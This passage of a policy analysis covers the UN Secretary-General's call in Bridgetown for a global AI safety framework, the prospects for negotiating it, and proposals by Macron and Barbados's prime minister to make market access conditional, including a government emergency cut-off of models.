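Guterres proposed the global framework at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. That was the Monday after the weapons conference ended without meeting his earlier deadline for a treaty. According to the UN's own account, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he asked governments to "begin discussions" on it. Xinhua reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. Governments could easily begin talks in that time, but completing a framework would be very fast by UN standards.

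The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot apply these rules alone. The most demanding part is independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, because the United States and China would have to let outsiders examine their companies' most valuable products. Guterres did not say which body should negotiate the framework or whether it should be binding. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

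The September 2027 review is a natural time to open negotiations because it falls within the year and the Assembly can vote. A two-thirds majority could call a conference even if the United States and China objected, but could not make them attend.

Two other speakers in Bridgetown suggested setting conditions on market access instead. Macron said by video that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call before they could sell in a country. The call had by then attracted 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every government to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". Countries can adopt such conditions without a vote at the UN. But a developer would lose little by leaving Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, so small states would need to set the same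 conditions together or persuade a large market such as the EU to join them.
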